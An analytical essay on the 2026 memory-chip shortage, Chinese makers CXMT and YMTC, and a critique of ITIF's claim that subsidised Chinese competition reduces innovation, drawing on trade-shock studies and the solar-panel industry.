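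Ordinary buyers have lost out further because memory makers are moving production from PCs and phones to servers, according to *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026). An analyst quoted in *Memory price surge clouds peak season* (Wang, 2026) expects Chinese brands to ship over 35 percent fewer smartphones in the fourth quarter than a year earlier.

### Has Chinese supply eased the shortage?

CXMT has lowered DRAM prices, but not by much. If it supplies 9 percent of the world's bits and each 1 percent cut in supply raises prices by 2 percent, prices would be about a fifth higher without it. That would matter to buyers, but it is small compared with an increase of several hundred percent. CXMT itself expected supply to stay tight through the second half of 2026 (Li, 2026, *CXMT sees tight DRAM supply through 2H26*), and its share of revenue slipped from 10 to 9 percent between the second and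 third quarters.

Chinese companies are having more effect on flash memory. TrendForce expects flash prices to fall by up to 5 percent in the first quarter of 2027 and to keep falling in the second (권, 2026, *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*). YMTC, now third in the world by shipments, is expanding and has become more willing to negotiate on price. Chinese cloud companies have also sharply cut their orders, partly because they can't get enough AI accelerators to use the storage. American export controls may therefore be making flash cheaper for everyone else.

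CXMT could have a larger effect on DRAM prices in 2028. Chen reports Morgan Stanley's estimate that the company could process 500,000 wafers a month by then, about 15 percent of the world's DRAM capacity. A former president of the Taiwanese memory maker Nanya believes CXMT's ten planned factories could push contract prices down if they succeed, according to EconoTimes' *China's Planned Fab Expansion May Weigh on DRAM Contract Prices* (2026). *China's memory race turns inward* (Han, 2026) reports that YMTC and CXMT are also preparing to enter each other's markets. The established companies' main new factories are due in 2028 too, so the next glut could begin that year.

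SK Hynix, however, has sold or is negotiating to sell almost all the DRAM it will make until 2029, and Samsung expects the shortage to last until 2028. Both companies have an interest in saying so, since customers who fear a shortage sign long contracts, and both have been wrong before about the end of a boom.

### ITIF's case against subsidised competition

Ezell argues in *Moore's Law Under Attack* that cheaper memory could still slow progress if it takes research money from the companies that do the most research. He points out that Chinese companies spent less of their revenue on research than American or European ones and got fewer patents for each dollar of sales. He argues that when subsidies help a Chinese company win an order, the money goes to a company that will do less research with it. He accepts that competition helps when customers choose the better product.

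ITIF estimated that Chinese policies led to about 5,100 fewer American semiconductor patents in 2019, when the US patent office granted about 19,500. ITIF calculated that foreign chip companies had four times as many patents per dollar of sales as Chinese ones, and assumed that without unfair policies Chinese companies' share of the market would have been a third of what it was.

Those assumptions seem to give a much smaller number. Chinese companies had 7.2 percent of the industry's revenue in 2019, by ITIF's own count, so their share would have been 2.4 percent. If a unit of Chinese sales produces one patent and a unit of foreign sales produces four, then

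with the policies: 7.2 × 1 + 92.8 × 4 = 378.4

without them: 2.4 × 1 + 97.6 × 4 = 392.8

The difference is 3.8 percent, or about 750 patents. This calculation would give 5,100 only if Chinese companies had about 38 percent of world sales. ITIF presumably used other figures too, but its headline number looks far too high for an industry in which Chinese companies were still small.

The calculation also assumes that patents rise and fall with sales. ITIF supports this with a correlation of about 0.9 between a chip company's revenue and its research spending the next year. But large companies have more of both, so the correlation would be high even if no company cut research after losing sales. Micron's accounts from 2022 and 2023 show that the short-term effect can be very different.

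ITIF also suggests that Chinese competition may explain why chipmakers invest a smaller share of their sales in plant and equipment. That share fell from 40.8 percent in the mid-1980s to 33.7 percent in the mid-1990s and 24.2 percent in 2019. Nearly half of the decline happened before China had much of a chip industry.

The effect on memory depends on which companies lose sales. In ITIF's figures for 2018, American companies spent 17.4 percent of revenue on research, Chinese companies 8.4 percent and South Korean companies 7.3 percent. Based on those figures, research spending would rise slightly if CXMT took sales from Samsung and SK Hynix. But the Korean figure is misleadingly low because it includes Samsung's phones and televisions, and the American figure is also a poor guide to memory.

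Ezell's mechanism can hardly be holding back research during the shortage. SK Hynix made an operating profit of about $62 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost 80 percent of its revenue. It could pay for far more research than it does now, and CXMT's sales do not stop SK Hynix from selling everything it makes.

A long slump would be a better test of Ezell's argument. If the state kept subsidising CXMT to build factories through heavy losses because it wanted a domestic supplier, prices could stay low for years and force out companies with better technology. Micron protected its research for one bad year, but Qimonda and Elpida eventually ran out of money. This version of the argument is plausible, although CXMT has not yet been large enough to have that effect.

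### What Chinese imports did to research elsewhere

Economists have tested the broader claim on companies that faced a surge of Chinese imports, and the two best-known studies reached opposite conclusions. Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2016) studied companies in twelve European countries between 1996 and 2007. Companies facing more Chinese competition patented more, bought more computers and became more productive, while less advanced companies shrank. To check that the imports were the cause, Bloom and his colleagues used the end of European quotas on Chinese textiles and clothing after China joined the World Trade Organization. Governments had set those quotas long before, so how much imports rose in each industry had little to do with that industry's technology at the time.

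Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation*, found the reverse for publicly traded American companies. To separate China's growing strength from changes in American demand, they used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries. Between 1991 and 2007, for each percentage point of a market that Chinese imports gained, the affected American companies' research spending fell by about 1 percent and their patents by slightly more. In the average industry, weighted by patents, China gained 6.5 points between 1999 and 2007, which implies that research spending was about 6 percent lower than it would otherwise have been.

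Research fell roughly in line with sales, as ITIF assumes. But the study compares more exposed companies with less exposed ones, so it can't show whether total research fell, and it doesn't count any new research in China.

In the raw data from the 1990s, Chinese import competition seems to go with more American innovation. This is because American patents in computers and electronics were already growing quickly before Chinese imports arrived, and the imports then grew fastest in that sector. When Autor and colleagues allowed for the earlier trends, the relationship turned negative. Comparing the growth of chip patents with the growth of Chinese competition could be misleading for the same reason.

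They also repeated the European quota test with American data. The estimate was again negative, so the choice of test does not explain the disagreement. This evidence is weak, though. The test used only 495 observations from industries with about 5 percent of manufacturing patents, and the estimate was not statistically significant once they allowed for each industry's own trend.

Autor and colleagues suspect the explanation is the inverted U in Aghion and colleagues' model, in which competition discourages companies that are far behind. Other researchers had found larger gaps between leading and lagging companies in American industries than in European ones. Within the United States, patents also fell most at companies that were initially less profitable and used less capital. Autor and colleagues also cite a study which found that companies that had already done a lot of research suffered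 less because they could make more distinctive products.

Campbell and Mau (2021) re-examined the European data and found that the positive effect on patents did not hold up under reasonable changes to the method. The American finding fits better with other research, including studies of American research spending and of innovation by Canadian companies. Chinese import competition probably reduced research at the average exposed American company, and its effect in Europe is uncertain.

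These studies are only a rough guide to memory chips. Today's memory makers use enormous amounts of capital and earn record profits, so they resemble the companies that suffered least. The quotas covered clothing and textiles, where patents matter much less than in chips.

### Solar panels

Chinese expansion went much further in solar panels. China had a tiny share of the world market before 2005 and more than 60 percent by 2011, according to ITIF. It estimates Chinese spending and loans for solar and wind together at $30 to $40 billion. Panel prices fell by roughly 80 percent between 2008 and 2013. Cheaper silicon and larger factories caused part of that fall, and European subsidies for buyers paid for much of the early growth.

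Many foreign manufacturers failed. America's Evergreen Solar and Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011, and Germany's Q-Cells, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, followed in 2012. Their research ended or passed to new owners. Solar patenting in the United States, Germany and Japan also fell after about 2011. It is hard to say how much of this China caused, because governments were cutting solar subsidies at the same time and some lines of research stopped looking promising once ordinary silicon became so cheap.

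Solar panels kept improving anyway. Typical commercial panels turned about 15 percent of sunlight into electricity in 2010 and more than 20 percent a decade later. Chinese factories got much of that gain by mass-producing a cell design from an Australian university. Foreign companies lost research capacity, but Chinese companies eventually did frontier research of their own. The manufacturer LONGi, for example, has recently set several efficiency records for cells that combine silicon with a second material.

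Chinese solar manufacturers could buy complete production lines from Western toolmakers, an advantage that CXMT lacks under export controls. Those sales brought the latest methods to China and earned the toolmakers money for further research.
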